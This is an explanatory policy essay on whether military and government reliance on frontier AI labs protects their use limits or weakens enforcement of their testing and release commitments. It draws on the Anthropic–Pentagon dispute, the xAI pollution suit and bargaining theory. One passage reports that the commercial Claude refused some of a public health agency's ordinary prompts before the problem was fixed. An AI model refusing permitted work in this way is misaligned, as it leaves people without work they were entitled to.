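# Does a government's dependence on an AI lab strengthen or weaken the lab's safety commitments?

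## How governments came to depend on AI developers

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are Anthropic, the maker of Claude; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google, the maker of Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, the maker of Grok. Within about two years these companies have become suppliers to the US armed forces and intelligence agencies. The military uses AI tools to sift information, handle classified material, plan operations and target weapons, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026). Most of the public evidence about this dependence is American, largely because a quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon ended up in court. (The Pentagon is the Department of Defense, which since September 2025 has also gone by the name Department of War.)

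The labs also make promises about safety, and it is unclear what happens to those promises once a government cannot easily replace the lab that made them. Imagine a lab whose model analyses intelligence for an army. The army asks to use the model for mass surveillance of its own country's citizens, and the lab refuses. The generals complain but keep paying, because no other model is ready for the army's secret networks. A year later, a regulator discovers that the same lab released a model without the safety tests it had promised, and prepares an order to withdraw it. Defence officials tell the regulator that the model is running in live operations and that they have no replacement, so the regulator hesitates. The army's dependence on the lab has protected the lab's promise not to allow mass surveillance but weakened its promise to test its models.

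Both halves of the story resemble real events, though at different companies and with messier endings. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by trying to shut the company out of government work. In June 2026 the Justice Department sided with xAI in a pollution suit brought by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, over gas turbines in Mississippi that power an xAI data centre. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* reports that the department called Grok's continued availability "a matter of paramount national security". Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, testified in support of the department's position that the military was already using Grok in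 Project Maven, its AI-assisted targeting programme.

The argument has not ended the lawsuit against xAI so far. *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the case but rejected its claim that it could end the suit on its own. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 November that xAI had then lost its own motion to dismiss. The company's liability is still undecided. The case concerns air pollution rather than AI safety, and the plaintiff is a private group rather than a regulator. Still, government lawyers could make the same argument against almost any penalty that threatened to interrupt a model the military uses.

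### Two kinds of commitment

A *use limit*, or red line, is a purpose for which a lab refuses to supply its model. The standard examples are Anthropic's two, which its chief executive set out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026): no mass domestic surveillance, and no weapons that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. A *development commitment* is a promise about how the lab builds, tests, secures, releases or pauses its models. When Anthropic announced its Pentagon contract in 2025, one sentence mentioned both "rigorous safety testing", which is a development commitment, and "strict usage policies", which are where a lab writes down its use limits.

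A lab imposes use limits on its customers and enforces them by refusing to sell. It owes its development commitments to the public or to a regulator, and a public body enforces them, if anyone does. A government that badly needs the product may therefore have to accept the use limits, but it has strong reason to be lenient about the development commitments. It may even want the lab to break them, since another three months of testing before release also delays the army's access to the model.

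Anthropic's limits show how much a use limit relies on the customer's need. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude: Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, keeps only a limited form of monitoring. The monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The company also cannot read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit".

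So if an official broke the clause, Anthropic might well never find out. Its practical remedy is to refuse the next contract or withhold the next model, and that remedy is worth about as much as the customer's desire for the next model. (A lab could also sue for breach, but it would have to learn of the breach first.)

A lab's commitments about how it builds and tests its models overlap with its limits on how customers use them. Amodei argued against autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that current models are too unreliable for the job, a judgment that a lab needs careful testing to support. Training can also produce refusals that no contract mentions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts, so the way Anthropic had trained the model temporarily limited the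 agency's use of it. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

### How the models reached classified networks

Software used with military secrets must run in a computing environment that the Defense Department has accredited for data of that sensitivity. The department grades these environments by "impact level". Impact Level 6 covers information up to "secret", one step below top secret, according to the news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*. The few companies accredited at this level include Palantir, a data-analysis firm that has long worked for defence and intelligence agencies, and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business.

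Anthropic entered the government's classified networks through Palantir and Amazon. In November 2024, Palantir and Anthropic announced that the Claude 3 and 3.5 models were available inside Palantir's AI Platform, in Palantir's Level 6 environment, which ran on Amazon's cloud. Analysts at agencies that already used Palantir could now ask Claude about documents that were not allowed to leave the secret network. This was a quick way in, but it made Claude a component of another company's product, so removing it later would mean partly dismantling that product. Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, and for more than a year Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*.

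According to the court, national security agencies began using Claude Gov in March 2025, again through partners' platforms. In June Claude was authorised for the most sensitive grades of unclassified government work. The Pentagon's security agency also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance that year, after vetting the company for 18 months. During this period, the usage policy for military customers already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In other respects it was looser than the commercial policy, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

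On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government may spend up to $200 million on each, though actual spending may be lower. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement for prototypes. All four contracts were meant to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself instead of answering one question at a time. The office added that it was already supplying generative models to military commands through an Army system, and to the wider department through platforms such as Advana, which handles data analysis, and the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and targeting. In August the General Services Administration, which buys for the civilian side of government, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches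 of government.

The Pentagon's four equal awards did not at first keep it from relying on a single company, Anthropic, for AI on classified systems. In February 2026 the military was using ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok only on unclassified systems, although all three suppliers had agreed to lift the guardrails that apply to ordinary users, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their models on classified networks, as Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*.

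### What makes a supplier hard to replace

*Indispensability* is how much a government would lose, and for how long, if it had to do without a given supplier. One way to measure it is the value of the supplier's product minus the value of the next-best alternative after switching costs. A company's indispensability therefore depends on the task and the date. Early in 2026, for example, an officer who wanted help with an unclassified memo could choose among several models, but an intelligence analyst could not.

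Quality is the most obvious source of dependence. One IT contractor told Air Force Times that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. This is one anonymous opinion from someone whose job had just become harder, but the newspaper found that many people in government also thought Claude was better. Quality is probably also the least durable advantage, since a rival's next release can erase it.

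Security approval takes longer, and estimates of the delay vary widely. Sources told Defense One (*It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, 2026) that the military might need three months or more to regain an equally powerful tool on its classified networks. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months, but he was talking about recertifying an existing system after replacing it with a new one. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was "simple". These accounts mostly describe different tasks. Installing a model on an already accredited server is quick, but getting a comparable model approved for secret data takes longer.

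Governments also come to depend on what people build on top of a model. The Maven Smart System contained prompts and workflows that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one source told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Palantir's Maven-related contracts have a potential value of more than $1 billion, several times the ceiling on Anthropic's award, so the size of a developer's contract can greatly understate how much its model matters to a government.

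The cost of changing staff habits is harder to estimate. Each model makes different kinds of mistakes, and people who use one for months learn which answers to check. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that staff would keep watching for Claude's errors while its replacement made new ones. An official said that after the order to remove Claude, some people went back to querying large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Others were slow to comply because they hoped the two sides would settle.

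The last source of dependence is a shortage of alternatives, though official accounts of that shortage vary. In February 2026 an official conceded to Axios that rival companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications. That same month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from. In June the Justice Department, defending xAI, counted only four cutting-edge models that could support national security work, and three that suited critical operations on secret and top-secret networks. The accounts differ partly because circumstances changed and partly because officials counted differently. But a government also has reason to overstate its options when bargaining with a supplier and to understate them when protecting one, so what happened when a supplier left is better evidence than either statement.

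### What the labs need from government

AI labs also depend on the government, though less through direct contracts than through its influence over their other customers. The ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon award was lower than the several hundred million dollars in revenue that Amodei says the company gave up by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A *supply chain risk designation* is a procurement measure that excludes a supplier from certain sensitive government systems on security grounds. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026), the Pentagon threatened to apply it in a way that would have made every company that does business with the military certify that it did not use Claude in its own work. Anthropic had recently said that eight of the ten biggest US companies were customers. It later argued in court that the government's ban could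 cost it billions in lost revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026).

Labs also need electricity for their data centres and the permits that go with it, which is why xAI wanted the Justice Department's support. They need advanced chips, and the US government controls where companies may export those. They need the government's goodwill, which they can lose quickly. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its clearance, and the court found that the Pentagon had identified no potential supply chain risk in the company before March 2026.

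The government and the lab can each hurt the other, and people disagree about how dependence affects the lab's safety commitments. Four answers are common. One is that dependence protects the lab's limits on use, because a customer with no other supplier has to accept the supplier's terms. Another is that dependence shields the lab from oversight, because a government will not punish a company whose product it cannot do without. Both could be true, since they concern different commitments. A third is that an elected government must not let a supplier veto lawful policy, however good the supplier's reasons. The fourth is that only legislation can preserve the limits, because a contract clause lasts only as long as the supplier has the bargaining power to keep it.

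## The case that dependence protects a lab's limits

A customer with no other supplier usually accepts the terms on offer. If the company with the best model also cares how people use it, the customer may accept the company's restrictions to get the model. People who hold this view conclude that a safety-minded lab should build the best models it can, sell them to the government, and rely on the government's need for those models to make it accept a ban on a few uses.

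### Why a cautious lab would seek government customers

Anthropic's early public case for working at the frontier was mostly about research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. A lab that worked only on small models could therefore not study those dangers or test those methods. The company admitted that this reasoning could backfire if safety research sped up the release of dangerous technology. It said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and had put safety research ahead of public release until the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

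By January 2026 Anthropic was also arguing that commercial success gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have. They call the company's strategy "a calculated bet" and write that if powerful AI is coming anyway, "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

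Supplying an army requires a further argument. In an essay published that same month, Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. On this reasoning, the sale and the use limits are both meant to defend democracies without making them less democratic. When the Pentagon threatened in February to drop the company, Amodei openly appealed to the department's need for its technology. He wrote that the department was free to choose other contractors, but "given the substantial value that Anthropic's technology provides to our armed forces", he hoped it would reconsider.

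On 3 March 2026, a few days after OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, chief executive Sam Altman told employees he hoped the company would have the best models and that these would encourage the government to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them", according to Business Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman addresses staff over Pentagon deal* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) defines a safety stack as the technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use in the real world. Altman assumed that officials would dislike these controls but tolerate them because the product was good.

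Some officials have spoken as if he was right. In Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), a defence official said of Anthropic, "The only reason we're still talking to these people is we need them." A month later, after the government had moved to ban the company, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that some federal leaders still wanted Claude for warfighting and cyber defence. They thought the United States was probably 6 to 12 months ahead of China in using AI for defence, and that Anthropic was a big reason for the lead. By April, an official was saying that "every agency" except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models, according to Tech Brew's *Washington just can't quit Anthropic* (2026). Most of these officials are anonymous, and anyone who hoped for a settlement had a motive to exaggerate the need. Even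 taken at face value, their comments show only that the government kept talking to Anthropic because it needed Claude, not that it accepted Anthropic's limits.

### The bargaining arithmetic

An *outside option* is what a bargainer gets by walking away. For the government, walking away means switching to the next-best model, so its outside option is the value of that model minus the cost of changing over. Indispensability, measured as before, is then the replacement loss, or S:

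S = value of the lab's model − (value of the alternative − switching costs)

Suppose the lab's model is worth 100 to the government, in whatever units officials use to weigh military advantage against money. The alternative is worth 80, and switching to it costs 15. Switching would give the government 65, so S = 100 − (80 − 15) = 35.

Now suppose the lab insists on a use limit. If the limit lowers the value of staying from 100 to 90, the government accepts it, because leaving is worth only 65. If the limit lowers the value of staying to 50, the government leaves. In general, the lab can successfully insist on any limit that lowers the value of staying by less than 35.

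A year later a rival has nearly caught up. Its model is worth 95, and switching costs only 2 because engineers have already installed it on the secret network. Leaving is now worth 93 and S has fallen to 7, so the government rejects even the limit that costs 10. Only the competition has changed, since the lab's model is as good as before and the limit is no more burdensome.

The example assumes that both suppliers charge the same price. A lab that charges 30 more than its rival has only 5 of its 35 left, which is too little to keep the limit that costs 10. Leverage used to raise the price can't also protect limits, so a lab that wants strict limits may have to charge less.

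It also matters whether the lab's rivals have limits of their own. On 27 February 2026 Altman told CNBC that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and that other companies independently agreed with them. OPB's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) noted that this could complicate any attempt to replace Anthropic. If both suppliers in the original example refuse the use that is worth 50 to the government, staying is worth 50 but switching is now worth only 80 − 50 − 15 = 15. The government then stays, provided it prefers a restricted model to none. So labs that share a limit can impose it even if the government would replace any one of them that imposed it alone.

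This works only while every supplier keeps the limit. A third supplier with no limits and a mediocre model worth 70 offers the government 70 − 15 = 55, which is more than the 50 it gets by staying. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Altman told his staff that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the government "We'll do whatever you want". A limit that makes the government give up only 10 is safer, because staying still leaves it with 90. Agreement among labs therefore matters most for the limits that governments mind most.

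The hardest number in the model to estimate is how much the government loses by accepting the limit, and much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was in effect about that number. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, its two exceptions had never held up the military's adoption of Claude, which suggests a loss near zero. Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions. If accepting two small exceptions means conceding that suppliers may set exceptions at all, the loss could be very large, even if no general ever wants to do what they forbid. An outsider can't tell how much of Hegseth's position was conviction and how much was bargaining.

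Officials can also reduce S on purpose. A senior official conceded in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that replacing Claude on classified systems would be massively disruptive, but the dispute made talks with the other labs more urgent. Within days xAI had a classified agreement, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later said he wanted all the labs on identical terms "because I need redundancy", Fortune (2026) reported. A lab that uses its leverage gives the customer a reason to replace it, and a customer who has just been alarmed is more willing to accept the disruption, which mostly happens only once.

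### Do outside options shape real bargains?

Economists have disagreed about how an outside option affects a bargain, even when both sides know all the numbers. The conventional approach treats the outside option as what a bargainer gets if talks fail, then splits the remaining gain equally. Under this approach, two people dividing 100 get 50 each if neither has an outside option. If one has an outside option of 30, that person gets 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65.

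Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested this conventional method and a rival prediction from game theory against the deals that people struck in a laboratory. In game theory, a person who is already getting 50 has no reason to leave for 30, so the other side can ignore the threat and the split should stay at 50–50. The outside option matters only when it is worth more than the deal on the table. If it rises to 60, game theory predicts that its holder will get 60, just enough to prevent a walkout, while the conventional method predicts 80. The game-theoretic prediction did well in comparison with the conventional one.

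If governments bargain this way, a lab's protection will tend to end suddenly rather than gradually. For the limit that costs 10, the government still does better by staying as its outside option rises from 65 to 89, so the lab doesn't need to concede anything. Once the option passes 90, the government can credibly demand that the lab drop the limit. A lab might therefore take years of contract renewals as evidence of its strength, then lose the limit at the next renewal.

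A later experiment largely contradicted the theory's exact predictions. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, tested every combination of four factors: whether players had outside options, how much delay cost them, how likely the bargaining was to end abruptly, and who moved first. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and the two sides often lost money they could have shared. Even so, behaviour tended to differ more between two situations when the theory predicted a bigger difference.

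In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had people earn the payoffs they would receive if talks failed. About a quarter of the time, one bargainer's fallback was worth more than half of the total, so an equal split would have left that person worse off than no deal. People still responded to their bargaining position less than theory predicts. If lab executives and officials behave similarly, a lab that is hard to replace will win fewer concessions than its S would allow, and the government will be slower to press its advantage when S falls.

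The direction of the effect probably carries over to states, since it is hard to see why a better alternative would make a government more patient with its supplier. The exact numbers almost certainly don't. Experimenters set the stakes and the rules in the laboratory, whereas officials have to guess what a rival's model will be worth on a secret network in six months, and can spend public money to improve that model. Officials also have to consider how future suppliers will react when they hear about the deal, which a student dividing a sum of money does not.

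The experiments suggest that two sides can miss an agreement that would have suited both. Something like this may have happened in 2026. On 4 March, five days after Hegseth had moved against Anthropic, Michael emailed the company that "we are very close here" on language. Axios reported that many people at Anthropic or advising Amodei thought the two sides had nearly reached a deal. Amodei, however, said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that the company had wanted a deal from the beginning but that the Pentagon had never accepted its exceptions in any meaningful way.

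### What a lab does with its leverage

A large S gives a lab bargaining power, which it could use to ask for strict use limits, or for higher prices, faster permits for its data centres or gentler regulators. The argument for dependence therefore rests on who is at the frontier, because a lab with no interest in limits would gain just as much power from being there.

Anthropic's record gives some support to the idea that a lab will use its influence to promote safety. Amodei has written that safety advocates, including Anthropic, have mostly pushed for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data on AI's effects on jobs. He called these measures inadequate but said they had felt like all that was possible. They are mixed evidence, since chip controls also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The refusal in February is stronger evidence, because the company kept its two limits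 despite explicit threats. But Askell and colleagues concede that a wiser civilisation would develop AI more cautiously and with less commercial pressure, and that competition shapes what Anthropic does.

That pressure creates a problem for the argument. S is large only while the lab's model is well ahead of the alternatives. A lab that delays a release for three months of extra testing lets its rivals catch up, and in the worked example that was enough to make it lose the limit. So a lab that relies on its lead to protect its use limits has a constant incentive to do less than its development commitments require. Anthropic had no position with the Pentagon to protect when it held Claude back from the public in 2022. A lab that now supplies the military has more to lose by waiting.

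### Whether the customer believes the threat

A use limit has force only if the government expects the lab to walk away when officials insist on the forbidden use. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study the related problem of how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call a commitment credible when the other side believes the promiser will keep it. One way to make a commitment credible is to "tie hands", which means doing something now so that breaking the promise later would hurt the promiser. States do this by making promises in public, where audiences at home and abroad can hold them to their word.

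Amodei's public statement committed Anthropic in much this way. Once he had announced that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, quietly backing down would have embarrassed it in front of its staff and customers. Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. That was roughly 1 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which Tech Brew put at $9 billion, and a third of 1 per cent by April 2026, when the figure had reached $30 billion.

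But Amodei also promised that if the Pentagon left, Anthropic would help it move to another provider without disrupting operations, and would keep its models available for as long as required. This weakened the company's bargaining position. If the lab's help cuts switching costs in the original example from 15 to 2, S drops from 35 to 22, which is too little to cover a limit that costs 30.

The lab had good reasons to make the promise anyway. Cutting off a model in the middle of a war could get people killed. It would also have confirmed Michael's fear, which Fortune reported he raised on a podcast, that a rogue developer might "poison the model" or train it to ignore instructions. Threatening a cutoff would put the most pressure on the military, but it would also be the threat most likely to persuade it never to depend on that supplier again.

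The lab may not be able to leave. The Washington Post reported that commanders had come to rely on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, concludes that a right to terminate may not be worth much in national security work. If so, beyond some point more dependence gives the supplier less leverage, because the government needs the product too much to let the supplier withdraw it.

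### Whether the customer keeps to the contract

Even after the government signs a contract containing the lab's limit, the lab still needs the government to honour it, and Tillipman explains why the usual remedies are weak. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier typically has to keep working during a dispute, and if it wins, it usually gets money, often months or years later. The AI deals appear to be mostly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the main procurement rules, so the supplier has whatever remedies it negotiated. Terminating the agreement stops future use but can't undo surveillance that has already taken place.

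Technical controls could do better, because they can block a forbidden use as it happens. Tillipman thinks OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection in its agreement, at least on paper. But officials who accept such controls while they need the model may later insist on removing them. Patell and Guest call this general problem a power shift, in which a promise that suits a state today may not bind it once it is much stronger. A government that accepts a limit when S is 35 may have several qualified suppliers by the time it wants the forbidden use.

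The arithmetic also assumes that switching suppliers is the worst thing the government can do to the lab. If officials can also punish the company outside the contract, for instance by going after its other customers, a large S is no longer enough to show that the lab will keep its limit. The lab has to weigh the limit against everything the government could take away.

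## The case that dependence shields a lab from oversight

The harshest penalty for a lab that skips its promised safety tests is a ban on government use of its models, but a ban also hurts an army that has no replacement for them. Both the lab and the officials who would have to sign the order know this. On this view, a lab can become too useful to punish, and then only its own goodwill makes it keep its promises about testing and release.

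### When exclusion becomes an empty threat

A government that excludes a lab suffers the replacement loss S, the same loss that protects the lab's use limits. Let B be the public's gain from the exclusion, including the warning to other labs. A government that weighs both will exclude the lab only if B is greater than S.

In the earlier example, S started at 35. Suppose excluding the lab for skipping tests is worth 20 to the public. The government would lose 35 to gain 20, so it does nothing. Once S falls to 7, the government excludes the lab for the same offence, because it would lose only 7 to gain 20.

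The use limit in that example, which cost the government 10, had the opposite fortune. It survived when S was 35 and failed when S was 7. The replacement loss that made the lab's refusal stick also made exclusion an empty threat. Between those two values, though, there is a range in which the lab can keep its limit and still has to fear exclusion:

| Replacement loss (S) | Does the government accept a limit that costs it 10? | Does it exclude the lab when exclusion is worth 20? |
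|---|---|---|
| 35 | Yes | No |
| 15 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | No | Yes |

Here the range runs from 10 to 20. It is wider when the limit is milder or the offence more serious, and an offence bad enough to make B 50 would get the lab excluded even at 35. So dependence mostly protects labs that commit minor or moderate offences. But nobody knows how serious a skipped test is until something goes wrong. If the model has a one in ten chance of containing a flaw that will do 200 worth of damage, B is 20. Defence officials can describe S in detail because it concerns software their staff use every day, but they can only guess at B because the accident hasn't happened.

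The condition also holds only if whoever decides takes the army's loss into account. A regulator with a narrow legal duty might not, and defence officials have even less influence over a court hearing a private lawsuit. The judge in the xAI pollution case let the Justice Department join the suit but did not let it end the case. Dependence should therefore shield a lab most where one president or minister controls both the regulator and the army.

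Whether the lab runs the tests depends on how likely it thinks the government is to exclude it for skipping them. Suppose skipping saves the lab 8 units of money and exclusion would cost it 60. If the lab puts the chance of exclusion at one in four, skipping has an expected cost of 15, which is more than the 8 it saves, so it runs the tests. If it is sure that the government will never exclude it, it expects to save 8 by skipping and lose nothing.

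### Penalties that leave the model running

A government that can't afford to exclude a lab can still fine it. The model keeps running, so the state doesn't lose S.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite described both this problem and this solution long before AI labs existed. In *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, he wrote that many agencies have only one effective power, which is to suspend or withdraw a licence. Taking a television station off the air is so drastic that a regulator can do it only for the most extraordinary offences, so the threat has "little credibility" the rest of the time. He proposed that regulators start with persuasion and escalate through warning letters, fines and prosecution before revoking the licence. A company that ignores one step then has good reason to believe the regulator will take the next.

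A small penalty, however, deters only if it is likely. Suppose the fine is 12 and skipping the tests saves the lab 8. If the lab expects to get caught nine times in ten, skipping costs it 10.8 on average, so it runs the tests. If it expects to get caught half the time, skipping costs only 6, so it takes the risk. With these numbers, the fine works only if the regulator catches more than two-thirds of violations. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, draws a similar conclusion from research on corporate crime. He finds little evidence that deterrent punishment of companies works, and much stronger evidence for detecting offences and responding with a mix of measures, such as enforced repairs and agreements to suspend a prosecution while the company reforms.

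A regulator could also order the lab to run the missing tests, or to hold back its next model until it has. If the current model is worth 100 to the government and the next one 110, the government loses 10 during the delay, because the army keeps the current model.

Fines and repair orders can still disrupt the service a government depends on. If an unsafe model has to go offline for a month to be repaired, the army goes without it for that month. A fine large enough to threaten the lab's survival also puts the service at risk, and so does a smaller one if the lab responds by threatening to leave. These penalties therefore suit a lab that hid a test result better than one whose deployed model is unsafe to run.

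### How leniency can reach the smaller penalties

A fine does little if the government later makes up the loss. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) describes a general form of this problem. A firm has a hard budget constraint when it can spend only what it earns. The constraint softens when another institution, typically the state, covers the firm's overspending through subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. The firm's expectations matter most. The more likely it thinks a rescue is, the softer its constraint and the less it responds to prices.

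A fine is in effect a price for breaking a promise. Suppose a lab that alone can serve the army's secret networks pays its fine of 12, then asks for 12 more in the next contract. The army may well pay, and skipping the tests would again cost the lab nothing. Applying Kornai's idea here stretches it, because he was writing about money rather than forgiven offences. But in a later study, *Soft budget constraint*, he found the syndrome in many kinds of organisation, not only loss-making socialist firms. He also held that single bailouts do not create it. By the same reasoning, one lenient decision about one lab is weak evidence that labs have come to count on leniency.

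Kornai, Maskin and Roland (2003), in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, compare the theory with other "dynamic commitment problems", in which a promise that is sensible when made becomes unattractive to keep. A government may sincerely announce that it will punish any lab that skips its tests. But once a lab has skipped them during a war, leniency looks better than punishment, and the lab could have predicted that.

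The American political scientist Charles Lindblom described a pressure on governments that works even when each firm is replaceable. In his 1982 article "The Market as Prison", he asked why democracies so rarely adopt sweeping reforms of business. His answer, as Farrelly (2007) explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, is that unemployment or a sluggish economy automatically punishes many reforms. A government can't command people to invest or hire, so it has to induce them. No party doubles the minimum wage overnight, because the voters who liked the idea would blame the party for the lost jobs. Nobody needs to lobby or make a threat for this to happen. In *Politics is no Match for Business*, Blokland sees the same "privileged position of business", as Lindblom called it in 1977, in how the German state of Brandenburg has dealt with Elon Musk since Tesla opened a factory there.

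Lindblom's argument implies that officials will hesitate over any AI rule that might lead labs to build fewer data centres or build them abroad. Finding a second supplier doesn't remove this hesitation. With two equally good labs, S would fall to little more than the cost of switching and the government could exclude either one, but a rule that bound both could still slow investment by both. Farrelly notes that in Lindblom's account the market represses change without stopping it, so the pressure on officials is a matter of degree. It should also deter them less from penalising one lab's misconduct than from imposing a new rule on the whole industry.

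Regulators may also fail to punish because they don't know what happened, or because they have come to see things as the industry does. *Regulatory capture* is the tendency of regulation to drift from the public interest towards the preferences of a concentrated industry. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely when innovation is fast, resources are concentrated, and the industry knows much more than its regulator. All three conditions are present in AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that regulated firms often shape rules in subtle ways, and that frontier labs could gain a great deal of political influence. Both works use capture as an argument against hasty or centralised regulation, so people who agree that labs could capture a regulator still disagree about whether to create one.

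Buying from a lab can make the knowledge gap worse. Vanderbilt law professor Ganesh Sitaraman and former White House official Alex Pascal write in *The National Security Case for Public AI* that outsourcing drains a government of knowledge and talented people. They draw on work by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington. An agency that has lost its engineers has to ask the supplier whether its product is sound. The engineers who remain may hope to work for the supplier one day, which gives them a reason not to antagonize it.

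Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, has expert staff but little legal power. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that labs give it early access to models at their own discretion and can withdraw that access at any time. The institute cannot compel a lab to disclose anything or stop a release that it considers unsafe. If a lab refuses access, no one has to tell Parliament or the public. The institute therefore has reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests. Rost gave the institute a failing mark for its power to correct or halt a model, and gave the US Food and Drug Administration, which can recall AI-enabled medical devices, a strong one. These are one person's ratings, and Rost concedes that the sample can't separate the effect of weak institutions from that of more capable models. Still, the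 comparison suggests that a law can give a regulator the access and power to act that the institute lacks.

### The argument as applied to AI labs

Sitaraman and Pascal describe a familiar argument in Washington that the United States needs its leading AI companies to beat China, so anything that restrains them, such as regulation or antitrust enforcement, helps China win. They cite Mark Zuckerberg's remark that breaking up the American technology giants would let Chinese ones dominate, and former Google head Eric Schmidt's preference for letting the industry regulate itself. In this argument, the companies are indispensable to the country as a whole rather than to one army network, so it can protect even a lab that sells the government nothing.

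The paper rejects the argument, partly because companies that seek profit don't always act in the national interest. It also warns that dependence weakens enforcement. Because the government has no alternative, a contractor with no competitors can demand concessions, charge more and act "with relative impunity" in its private business. This is almost exactly the shielding claim, since the government's need for the contractor's work makes it lenient about the contractor's other business. But the paper dates from September 2024, before Claude reached the secret networks, so for AI labs it is a prediction.

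Leicht, who writes about AI policy, looks at a financial version of the problem in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had suggested a federal "backstop" for the company in a newspaper interview. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, and Altman disowned the idea. Leicht doubts that OpenAI mainly wanted a rescue. He thinks it benefits from seeming too big to fail, because that impression makes it politically harder to end the support that AI companies rely on, such as help with permits for data centres. The company's many deals strengthen the impression, since each gives another firm or foreign government a stake in its survival.

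Leicht also explains why the strategy may not work. Governments rescue companies for their jobs or their strategic value, and OpenAI employs comparatively few people. A crash would cast doubt on the claim that AI is strategically vital. Other firms could hire OpenAI's staff and use its computing power, and AI is so unpopular that a bailout could damage the politicians who approved it. Sacks held that the government needs AI but not OpenAI in particular. Leicht thinks this distinction would be hard to maintain, because OpenAI's failure could drag down much of the industry.

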